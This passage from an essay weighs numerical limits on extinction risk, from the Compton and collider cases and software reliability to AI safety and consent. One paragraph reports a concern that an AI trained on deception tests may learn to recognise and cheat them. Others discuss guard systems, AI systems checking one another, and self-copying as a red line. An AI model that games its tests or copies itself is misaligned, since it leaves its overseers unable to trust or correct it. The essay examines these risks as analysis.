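Another objection is that limits like Kent's would halt most human activity. Kent replies that regulators already widely use limits of one in a million, and that people could often achieve far lower ones for a specific danger if they tried. For RHIC, he thinks more theoretical work, and perhaps cautious experiments to test the new physics before running the machine in full, would almost certainly have reduced the bound by a large factor. He accepts that his policy would delay some interesting experiments and might prevent others. He would reconsider it if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but he wants critics first to name the activities it would prevent.

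This is a good answer for particle physics, where a delay of a few years does little harm. But if the project is a cure for a disease, people die while researchers work to reduce the risk by another factor of ten. Kent's reply also assumes that we can confine the policy to a few recognised dangers. An imaginative person can invent a route to extinction for almost any new technology, and a limit of 10⁻²² would then require an argument against each route.

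A related objection is that people don't try to live as long as possible. They climb mountains and eat badly, and perhaps humanity should be equally relaxed about very small risks. Kent grants that this is arguable. He counts lives because that value is more widely shared than most, and people don't agree on any other basis for an extinction policy that everyone could accept. The comparison with individuals is also weak, because a climber mostly risks her own life.

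### Natural extinction risk as the yardstick

Some people prefer to compare a new risk with the risk of extinction that humanity has always faced. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a yearly chance of 10⁻⁸. Kent thinks it very plausible that such an impact would kill everyone, but lowers the estimate by up to a factor of ten in case it wouldn't. That puts the natural risk between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the asteroid test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 10⁻⁹ a year. A more cautious version requires it to be very small compared with that.

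People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven, the American laboratory that runs RHIC, discussed this test as a possible defence of the collider bounds. The bound of one in 50 million over ten years is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, so it narrowly fails even the looser version of the test. A project exactly at the limit would cause about eight expected deaths a year.

Many thoughtful people find the comparison with asteroid risk reasonable and many others find it irrational. Kent sides with the second group. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their agreement could not justify those deaths by pointing out that nature kills far more. The asteroid risk is also not fixed, because people can look for dangerous asteroids and try to deflect them. If they succeeded, the risk would fall, and projects that had passed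 the test would begin to fail it.

The test gives even stranger results when the baseline includes dangers that people have created. If a new risk only had to be smaller than the existing total, a world close to nuclear war could accept projects that a peaceful world would have to forbid. The comparison is useful for judging how much a project would change humanity's prospects, but it isn't enough to decide whether the project is worth doing.

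### When refusing is dangerous too

Compton's limit shows how much the alternative to a gamble can matter. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton reportedly said he had decided not to proceed if the chance was greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent finds no basis for such a figure in the scientists' analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested to Kent through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large" as an estimate of the risk. We can still use the figure as evidence of how much risk Compton thought acceptable.

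About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit of a three-in-a-million risk of extinction meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed around 60 million people in six years, or 27,000 a day. If only people then alive counted, the limit was cautious provided the bomb could shorten the war by a single day. If 10¹⁷ future lives counted too, the expected loss was 300 billion lives, which no plausible shortening of the war could justify.

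MIRI's engineer says Compton would rather have risked the Nazis getting the bomb first than accept any risk higher than this. Germany surrendered before the first test in July 1945, although the war with Japan continued. An estimate of the danger of refusing a gamble can therefore be out of date by the time the gamble takes place.

The forum post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that this reason for accepting a higher risk is missing in the case of superintelligence, because humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could remove. It concludes that we should tolerate considerably less risk from superintelligence than we do of a skyscraper collapsing. The premise may be true, but the objection doesn't depend on such a threat. A gamble can lower the total risk of extinction without being humanity's only hope, and if the present course carries even a modest yearly danger,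 delay adds risk.

Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids would eliminate a natural extinction risk of one in a billion a year, but had a one in a trillion chance each year of causing extinction itself. It would reduce the danger by 99.9%, yet exceed Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ by a factor of 1,000. A government that applied the limit without considering the risk from asteroids would ban the system. Engineering standards seldom create this problem, because passengers are safe if an airline cancels a flight. A limit on extinction risk makes sense only if it applies to how much a project adds to the total risk.

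### Numerical limits for AI

Much of the recent discussion of such limits concerns AI, though hardly anyone besides Russell has proposed a number for extinction. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe how a company could use a risk limit. The company would first set the highest probability it would accept for a given harm. It would then trace how an AI system could lead to that harm, and work out how capable the system would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. In everyday decisions it would rely mainly on tests for those capabilities, because direct estimates of the risk are still too unreliable.

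Koessler and colleagues want the numerical limit to inform decisions but not settle them. With a limit, a company has to say how much risk it will accept before it sees the results, which makes it harder to excuse whatever risk it finds. But the company then has a reason to produce low risk estimates. Whoever sets the limit must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make those choices, and they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

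At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. A company could keep this promise by listing dangerous capabilities, without stating any probabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds no single method in other industries that AI developers could adopt unchanged. For medical devices, American regulators consider the chance of a malfunction, the chance that it harms the patient and the number of patients exposed. The dangers of AI may depend more on what a system knows or can do than on these factors.

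*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is more critical of the missing numbers. It argues that because society has never agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, the technology's promoters have been able to use arms-race logic in place of a safety standard, and can also use the terms of safety engineering to make claims that nobody can check.

Russell told an Indian summit that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). But he told Handelsblatt that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft, because people can use AI in so many ways. He therefore proposes "behavioral red lines", actions that a system must never take, such as copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Red lines are easier to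 write than a limit on extinction risk, but showing how much of that risk they would remove takes a separate argument.

No regulator or major developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on extinction risk, though the evidence is much firmer for 2025 than for 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable but doesn't specify a probability. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative thresholds tied to risk. That month, MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published even a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

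He roughly estimates how far AI might be from Compton's limit, starting from a 5% to 10% chance of extinction, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce this by one or two nines, and a massive investment in safety research by one more. Three nines would reduce a 5% risk to one in 20,000, about 17 times what Compton would accept.

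## Showing that a gamble meets the limit

Estimates like these rest on judgement, because nobody can repeat the gamble to check them. Engineers have a milder version of this problem when they must show that a machine almost never fails. They can test several copies of the machine, but for the strictest limits on failure even that takes far too long.

### Testing for a billion hours

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, an engineer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. That takes about 3/λ hours, which is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 340 years, and if one of them failed, the test would have to run longer.

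Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined this problem for software that controls machines such as aircraft. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

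Extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers fix its bugs still requires impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

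Testing is more practical when a system makes few decisions and each test is quick. If a system made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing might be enough. Butler and Finelli doubt that this helps much, because systems that make few decisions usually take longer over each one. Someone could also simulate an extinction gamble billions of times on a computer, but every run would use the same assumptions about the world, so a mistake in those assumptions would affect every run.

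Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion after considering testing, extrapolation from past bugs, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They found that engineers could demonstrate somewhat higher reliability by combining these kinds of evidence, but not enough. They saw no solution for systems that relied on complex software.

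### Why airliners are safe all the same

Strigini (2025) recalled in a workshop talk that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim to have met a requirement of one in a billion. Strigini also pointed out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. A system can therefore be very reliable even if nobody could have proved it beforehand.

Redundancy is part of the explanation. An engineer can show with 95% confidence that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours by running 100 pumps for about four months without a failure. If an aircraft has two such pumps and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is at most one in ten billion. This doesn't work for two copies of one program, which contain the same bugs and fail together. Manufacturers can have separate teams write their own versions, but Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test whether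 the versions fail independently at such low rates.

For software, aviation relies more on examining the design. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how this reduces the testing needed. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. If a thorough review has also made them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, the same test supports a prediction of another 10n hours without failure.

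A new type of airliner might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. Each year's record then supports flying more aircraft the next year. Investigators also look into every incident, and airlines correct the faults they find. Koopman has criticised the method when it rests on tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early passengers bear more risk than later ones, but they think this is acceptable as long as the risk is low enough at every stage.

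No one could learn from an extinction after it happened. People can learn only from smaller failures that happen first, and some gambles may not produce any. Without such failures, the remaining doubt about the design matters much more. If reviewers are 95% confident that a project has no fatal flaw, and such a flaw would cause extinction one time in ten, the risk is at least 0.5%, however safe the project would be without the flaw.

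### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a general formula. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The chance that a reader should believe is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

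Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. The reader can therefore count on only six nines of safety (99.9999%) instead of nine. This would still be true if the calculation were refined until it gave one in a trillion.

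A 1 in 1,000 chance that a risk analysis is seriously flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Risk analysts probably make serious errors less often, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their rate is many orders of magnitude lower.

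Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time did not include heating by radioactivity. The model was wrong in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy, so they expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15. Fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

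How much these errors matter depends on the risk of extinction if the safety argument is flawed. The table shows the highest chance of a flaw that each of three limits allows, assuming that a sound argument would rule out extinction.

| Risk of extinction if the argument is flawed | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 1 million | Limit of 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
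| 1 in 1,000 | Any | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | Any | Any | 1 in 1,000 |

An argument of ordinary quality can show that a gamble meets a strict limit when the danger is far-fetched. If experts already find the danger plausible, reaching nine nines would require a better argument than any people are known to produce.

One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true in general but not when the claimed risk is tiny, because almost any other figure would be higher. Another objection is that the formula would make even dropping a pencil look dangerous, since nobody can show with certainty that it won't destroy the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

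Their own argument could be flawed too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Whether the atmosphere would burn

The first atomic bomb test is an early case in which everyone's safety depended on an argument. At Los Alamos, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller studied whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen nuclei in the air to sustain one, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was even less likely. They judged hydrogen in clouds of steam from the oceans to be less dangerous.

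As Kent notes, their paper gives no figure for the risk but mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Compton's reported figure of just under three in a million must therefore have come from somewhere else. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected the interview even though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. Hans Bethe dismissed the number as invented. He regarded the analysis as definitive and thought it allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, because no plausible explosion could create the conditions for a runaway reaction.

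Bethe's position is reasonable as a description of the physics, but someone deciding whether to go ahead also has to consider whether the physicists could be wrong. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there was one, the risk would have been one in a million, not far below Compton's figure, though the chance of disaster given a flaw may well have been much smaller. At Castle Bravo, nine years after the first test, an incomplete list of reactions misled experts at the same laboratory, which suggests that the chance of a serious flaw was not negligible. The atmosphere's survival doesn't show how large the risk was, since a test with a three in a million risk of disaster would almost always end safely.

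### The collider bounds

In the debate over the RHIC collider, physicists did publish numbers for the risk. A strangelet, or lump of strange matter, could destroy the Earth only if strange matter was stable, strangelets could carry a negative charge and the collider could produce them. The strangelet would then have to survive its first collisions with ordinary matter and keep absorbing nuclei. Most physicists find the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

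Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, and Dar and colleagues used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. The table gives their upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years.

| Argument | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Busza and colleagues, more cautious | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
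| Busza and colleagues, most cautious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, rapid destruction | 1 in 50 million | – |
| Dar and colleagues, destruction over as long as a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | – |

In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that the two weaker bounds still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replies that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues also described Dar's main bound as 100 million times lower than safety required, but a bound 100 million times higher would be 200%, which rules out nothing. Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they said the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years.

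Kent later suggested how the physicists might have gone wrong. On the most cautious assumptions in their first version, if a collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets would have formed on the Moon during the Moon's lifetime. Its chance of surviving them would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore poor evidence against a risk of that size.

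The Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years, and the arithmetic is the same as for a flight computer that has run without failing. To be 95% confident, the bound must allow for three expected strangelets instead of one. That raises the most cautious bound in the first version from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300, and the revised one from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 33,000.

After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions. They said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient without the bounds. They also accepted that further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the bounds. Kent calls this an adequate scientific response but is troubled by how the first version was used outside the journal. As he understands it, the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis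 of that version. He knew of no attempt to seek fresh approval, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

Kent's own published article gave the most cautious of these bounds as twice its true value, and he corrected it in 2015 after a reader questioned the figure. The error made no difference to his argument. Many flaws are similarly harmless, so in the formula of Ord and colleagues, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw can be low.

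As Kent stresses, the figures in the table are bounds, not estimates, and if current theory is right the true risk is zero. It would therefore be wrong to say that physicists thought RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Compton's figure, by contrast, took the form of an estimate. A bound can also be wrong if there is an error in the reasoning behind it. Dar's argument needed around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

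In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. That survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived. After correcting for this effect, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than Dar's figure. But their estimate depends on a model of how fast planets formed and on a disputed kind of reasoning about observers.

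A single mistake was less likely to undermine the safety study for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's successor to such machines. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against danger from tiny black holes. Several theories imply that they would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

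If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a billion. The arguments are probably not fully independent, since they all rely on current physics. Kent makes the same point about RHIC, where the bounds from nature rely on some of the theory they are meant to support.

Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC study did not settle the question. If people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the study had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They called it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. Their standard seems too demanding for a danger that requires several unlikely things to be true at once. For strangelets, someone who gave each of the first three conditions an independent one in ten chance would already be down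 to 0.1%. But Ord and colleagues were right that physicists had to defend the figure instead of leaving it out.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The physicists never published such a figure, and the paper objects that it would mean little if the chance of an error in the estimate was much larger. Even if each of the three LHC arguments had only an independent one in a million chance of being wrong, the probability that all three were wrong would be 10⁻¹⁸. Anyone claiming 10⁻⁴⁰ would then have to show that a disaster would be extraordinarily unlikely even in that case.

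### Whether these methods work for AI

Collider physicists could at least describe what their machine did. In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI complained that people who worried about extinction from AI had foolishly rejected the safety practices of other engineering fields. He later called for a specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

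Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, answers him by drawing on his former job at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of the Parker Solar Probe. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as giving a measurement every few milliseconds with limited noise, and under what conditions. They had models that predicted each part's performance from its components, and they designed tests that might reveal gaps in the models. The solar probe part then worked at the first attempt in the Sun's corona, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

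That success shows that engineers can sometimes get a new device right on the first try. But Byrnes thinks nobody could write a similar specification for an AI able to found and run a company by itself. In 1994, Jeff Bezos couldn't have written down how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. Much of such an AI's value would come from doing things its developers had not thought of.

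Byrnes still calls these practices the bare minimum for getting something to work the first time in a very new situation, though he says nobody is close to being able to apply them to AGI. He expects that a useful specification would have to describe an AI's motives more than its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write or test one.

One reply is that developers need to specify only what an AI must not do. Byrnes answers that a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it obeys only the letter. If it obeys the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will obey either. This argument is persuasive for rules that the AI itself has to follow, but it applies less to barriers outside the AI. A commenter gives the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers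 can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent.

Another commenter would start with narrow tasks, such as trying to make a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this with a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. It may not be as reliable in the new conditions. Improving AI gradually doesn't remove the problem either. If a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful won't make the full-sized bomb safe.

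MIRI's reliability engineer worries about failures that nobody notices, such as a flat spare tyre that goes undetected until the driver needs it. Developers sometimes test an AI in simulated situations where it could gain by deceiving them. If they train it to pass these tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise and cheat the tests. The MIRI essay warns that such training can turn visible failures into hidden ones. For a nines requirement, this is worse than having too few tests, because more successes might only show that the AI had become better at passing tests.

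Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three ways to make a system dependable:

- avoiding faults in the first place, by understanding the design thoroughly
- tolerating faults, by catching errors before they do harm
- recovering after a failure

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the first infeasible for AI at present because developers can't explain in detail how a trained model works. Current methods, such as random testing and deliberate attacks on a model, give them "very low confidence". Recovery can't help against extinction, though its techniques could provide early warning.

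The remaining option is fault tolerance. Bloomfield and Rushby would surround an AI with guards, which are simpler components that block dangerous actions and that engineers can check thoroughly. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. But a guard on a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, so it may need AI itself. A guard against extinction would also need a clear definition of the actions to block, so Byrnes's difficulty over specifications would still apply, though on a smaller scale.

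Developers could also run many AI systems and have them check one another. One of Byrnes's commenters suggests that if 99.9% of them behaved well, people could build a reliable institution from unreliable members, as they do with humans. But copies of one model share its flaws, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that even when systems are developed separately, engineers can rarely calculate how much safety the differences add.

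They tentatively suggest a failure rate of 10⁻¹² for existential risks from AGI. If that means one failure in a trillion hours, showing it by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 340 million years. They, Byrnes and MIRI's engineer describe no current method for showing that an AGI meets such a limit. The engineer would therefore hold off building superintelligence, while Byrnes wants researchers to understand more deeply how it would work. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards are practical for AI with a limited job, but much less so for a system that might outthink the guards' designers.

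### Using a limit that nobody can verify

According to MIRI's engineer, mature industries don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety at the required level of confidence. Applied to extinction, this rule would have us refuse any gamble that we couldn't show meets the limit. With a limit of nine nines, that would ban nearly every gamble that could plausibly cause extinction, and the rule's supporters should defend it as a ban. The rule also depends on refusal being safe, but nobody can show to nine nines that humanity will survive on its present course. If neither option can be shown to meet the limit, we have to compare our best estimates of the two risks.

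Showing that a project breaks a limit is much easier than showing that it meets one. If its own leaders put the risk at 1%, it exceeds a limit of one in a million by a factor of 10,000, and nobody needs a test to establish that. MIRI's engineer says that several heads of leading AI companies have stated or implied risks far above Compton's three in a million. They could dispute that limit or argue that refusing the gamble would be more dangerous, but they couldn't claim that the risk is too hard to measure to tell whether it exceeds the limit.

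A limit can also place a burden of proof on those who want to take the risk. Some people object that this is unfair where no objective probabilities exist. Such probabilities supposedly did exist before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, when engineers had warned against the launch. Price replies that those engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough expert judgements.

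The burden is fair only if someone can meet it. Kent wants institutions to agree in advance on acceptable bounds on risk and, long before an experiment, to commission research from experts with no stake in it. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other. They also suggest having independent groups repeat the calculations and, where possible, checking the same model's predictions against smaller, more common accidents.

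Work of this kind might support a limit of three nines even for a fairly plausible danger. Suppose success would end a 7% risk of catastrophe per century, so that avoiding a year's delay justifies an added extinction risk of 0.07%. If a flawed safety argument would leave a 10% risk, the argument can have up to a 1 in 140 chance of being flawed. A careful argument with independent checks might be that reliable. Meeting Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would require a chance of error below one in 100 trillion, so no argument could ever meet a burden of proof set at that level.

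A target can guide effort even when nobody can confirm that a project has reached it. Three thousand successful trials can support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, provided they reproduce the conditions of real use. Supporting a claim of 1 in a million the same way would take three million trials, which is often impractical, so engineers have to rely much more on understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that moving from everyday to critical reliability takes different methods, not just more effort with the old ones.

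The formula for flawed arguments also shows that a second, independent argument could lower the estimated risk far more than a more precise version of the first. Better still, designers may be able to remove the dangerous mechanism. Nobody needs to calculate the chance that a civil nuclear reactor will explode like an atomic bomb, for example, because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material.

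## Who may accept the risk for everyone

Even if a project's risk were within the limit, someone would need the right to go ahead with it. A heart patient may accept a 5% chance of dying in surgery in return for many more years of life. A surgeon who operated without asking him would seriously wrong him, even if the odds were good and the patient survived.

Bostrom's comparison of humanity with a heart patient leaves out that the patient chooses for himself, whereas a company or a government would take the gamble on behalf of eight billion people. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports Stuart Russell's complaint that governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bostrom objects to comparisons with roulette because refusing the gamble is dangerous too. His objection is about the odds, while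 Russell's complaint is about who has the authority to accept them, so both could be right.

Russell directs the charge at governments. He believes that the CEO of each leading AI company would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the CEO. If he is right, the CEOs aren't free to refuse the gamble either.

If everyone had to consent, one person could veto a cure for all the others, who never consented to going without it. A company couldn't simply pay people to accept the risk either. *Risky Business*, a think-tank paper, uses air pollution to explain that a market can't help until someone decides who holds the right. If I am entitled to clean air, the polluter must offer me enough to accept the pollution, but if he is entitled to pollute, I must pay him to stop and can offer only what I can afford.

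Suppose a company wants to take a 1% risk with everyone's lives, and people have a right not to be exposed to it. If each person asked for $100,000, the American value of avoiding a 1% chance of dying, the total would be $800 trillion. Even a tenth of that would be far more than any company could pay. If the company instead has the right to gamble, the poorest people can offer it almost nothing to stop.

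### What each person could object to

Contractualists, who ask what people could reasonably reject, disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome is known.

Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects in advance. Suppose a vaccine removes a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from a disease but has a 1 in a million chance of killing the child who receives it. Among 100 million children it would kill about 100, but it improves every child's chances, so on this view nobody can reasonably reject it.

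The same reasoning can justify a gamble with extinction. Suppose success would add 40 healthy years to every life. The table shows the highest risk at which different people would still gain years on average.

| Person | Years left if humanity refuses | Highest risk at which the person gains |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 60 | 40% |
| Average person | 40 | 50% |
| 80-year-old | 8 | 83% |
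| Patient with a fatal illness | 1 | 98% |

At any risk below 40%, all four gain. Above 40%, the 20-year-old can object to taking the gamble, but the patient can object to refusing it. At 45%, taking it would shorten the 20-year-old's life by five years on average and lengthen the patient's by about 22. If the larger complaint takes priority, the highest acceptable risk is about 57%, where the two complaints are equal.

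A common objection to ex ante contractualism is that it seems to allow terrible sacrifices. It would seem to permit a government to choose one person in a million by lot and kill them in medical experiments that added a year to everyone else's life, since everyone's prospects would improve before the draw. Defenders reply that the government would also have to justify itself after the draw, when it knew whom it was about to kill and that person could object. In both the vaccine programme and the gamble, those responsible never know in advance whom they will kill.

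On the ex post ("afterwards") view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on what happens to them, not on how likely it was. The 100 children killed by the vaccine therefore have the strongest possible complaint. But without the vaccine, the disease would kill 100,000 children, whose complaints would be just as strong, so the ex post view can allow the vaccine too.

Taken literally, ex post contractualism forbids even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction for a minor convenience, because death is so much worse than inconvenience. It would also forbid air travel for pleasure, since a plane might fall on someone who never flies. If the gain is a cure, patients who would die without it have a comparable complaint against refusing the gamble. An ex post contractualist who wants to rule out the gamble would then have to add that killing people is worse than failing to save them.

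A more moderate version of the ex post view weights each complaint by the chance that *anyone* will suffer the harm. This hardly weakens complaints about the vaccine, because some children are almost certain to die. But in the extinction gamble, the chance that anyone is killed is the same as each person's own chance, so the moderate ex post view discounts the complaint exactly as the ex ante view does. The dispute between the ex ante and ex post views therefore matters much less for extinction than for vaccines.

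### A fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. On his view, others may expose you to risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from a society with roads, and each driver must follow the same rules.

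The gamble could pass this test only if the people exposed to it also shared in its benefits. If a company sold its cure at a price only rich people could afford, poor people would bear the same risk of extinction and get nothing for it. The company would wrong them at any value of p. Bostrom notes that the citizens of a leading country, or the people who carried out a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside his paper.

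Fairness also requires that others may impose similar risks. That works for driving, because millions of people can impose small risks on one another without destroying the society that benefits them, but it doesn't work for extinction. If each of 200 countries could take one independent gamble with a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, the total risk would be 18%. A fair system would need a limit on the total risk for the whole world and a way to divide it among countries, and Hansson's test doesn't give a figure for that limit.

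### Old and young, rich and poor

Age affects the limit even more when people can wait instead of gambling now. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year and success would bring Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan. In his basic timing model, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to gamble once the risk falls to 66%. Someone with a 1 in 500 chance of dying each year should wait until the risk is about 2%, although that figure will rise as they get older.

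Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, may therefore favour an earlier launch than someone who counts everyone equally would.

This argument depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old will probably die sooner than a 20-year-old but has already had a long life. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete after about 70 years. On that view, the young would have the most to lose, and the best launch date would be significantly later.

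He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would gamble them for better ones.

In Jones's model of an AI that raises growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable yearly risk also depends on how much a person already consumes. The table shows this risk at three levels of consumption, calculated with his formula. With a higher γ, the value of extra consumption falls faster as a person consumes more.

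| Yearly consumption | Highest yearly risk, γ = 1 | Highest yearly risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

At γ = 2, the poorest of the three would accept five times as much risk as the richest. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, which new technology doesn't guarantee. Even if poor people would accept more risk, it may only be because they badly need the money. A government could meet some of that need by sharing existing wealth, without endangering anyone.

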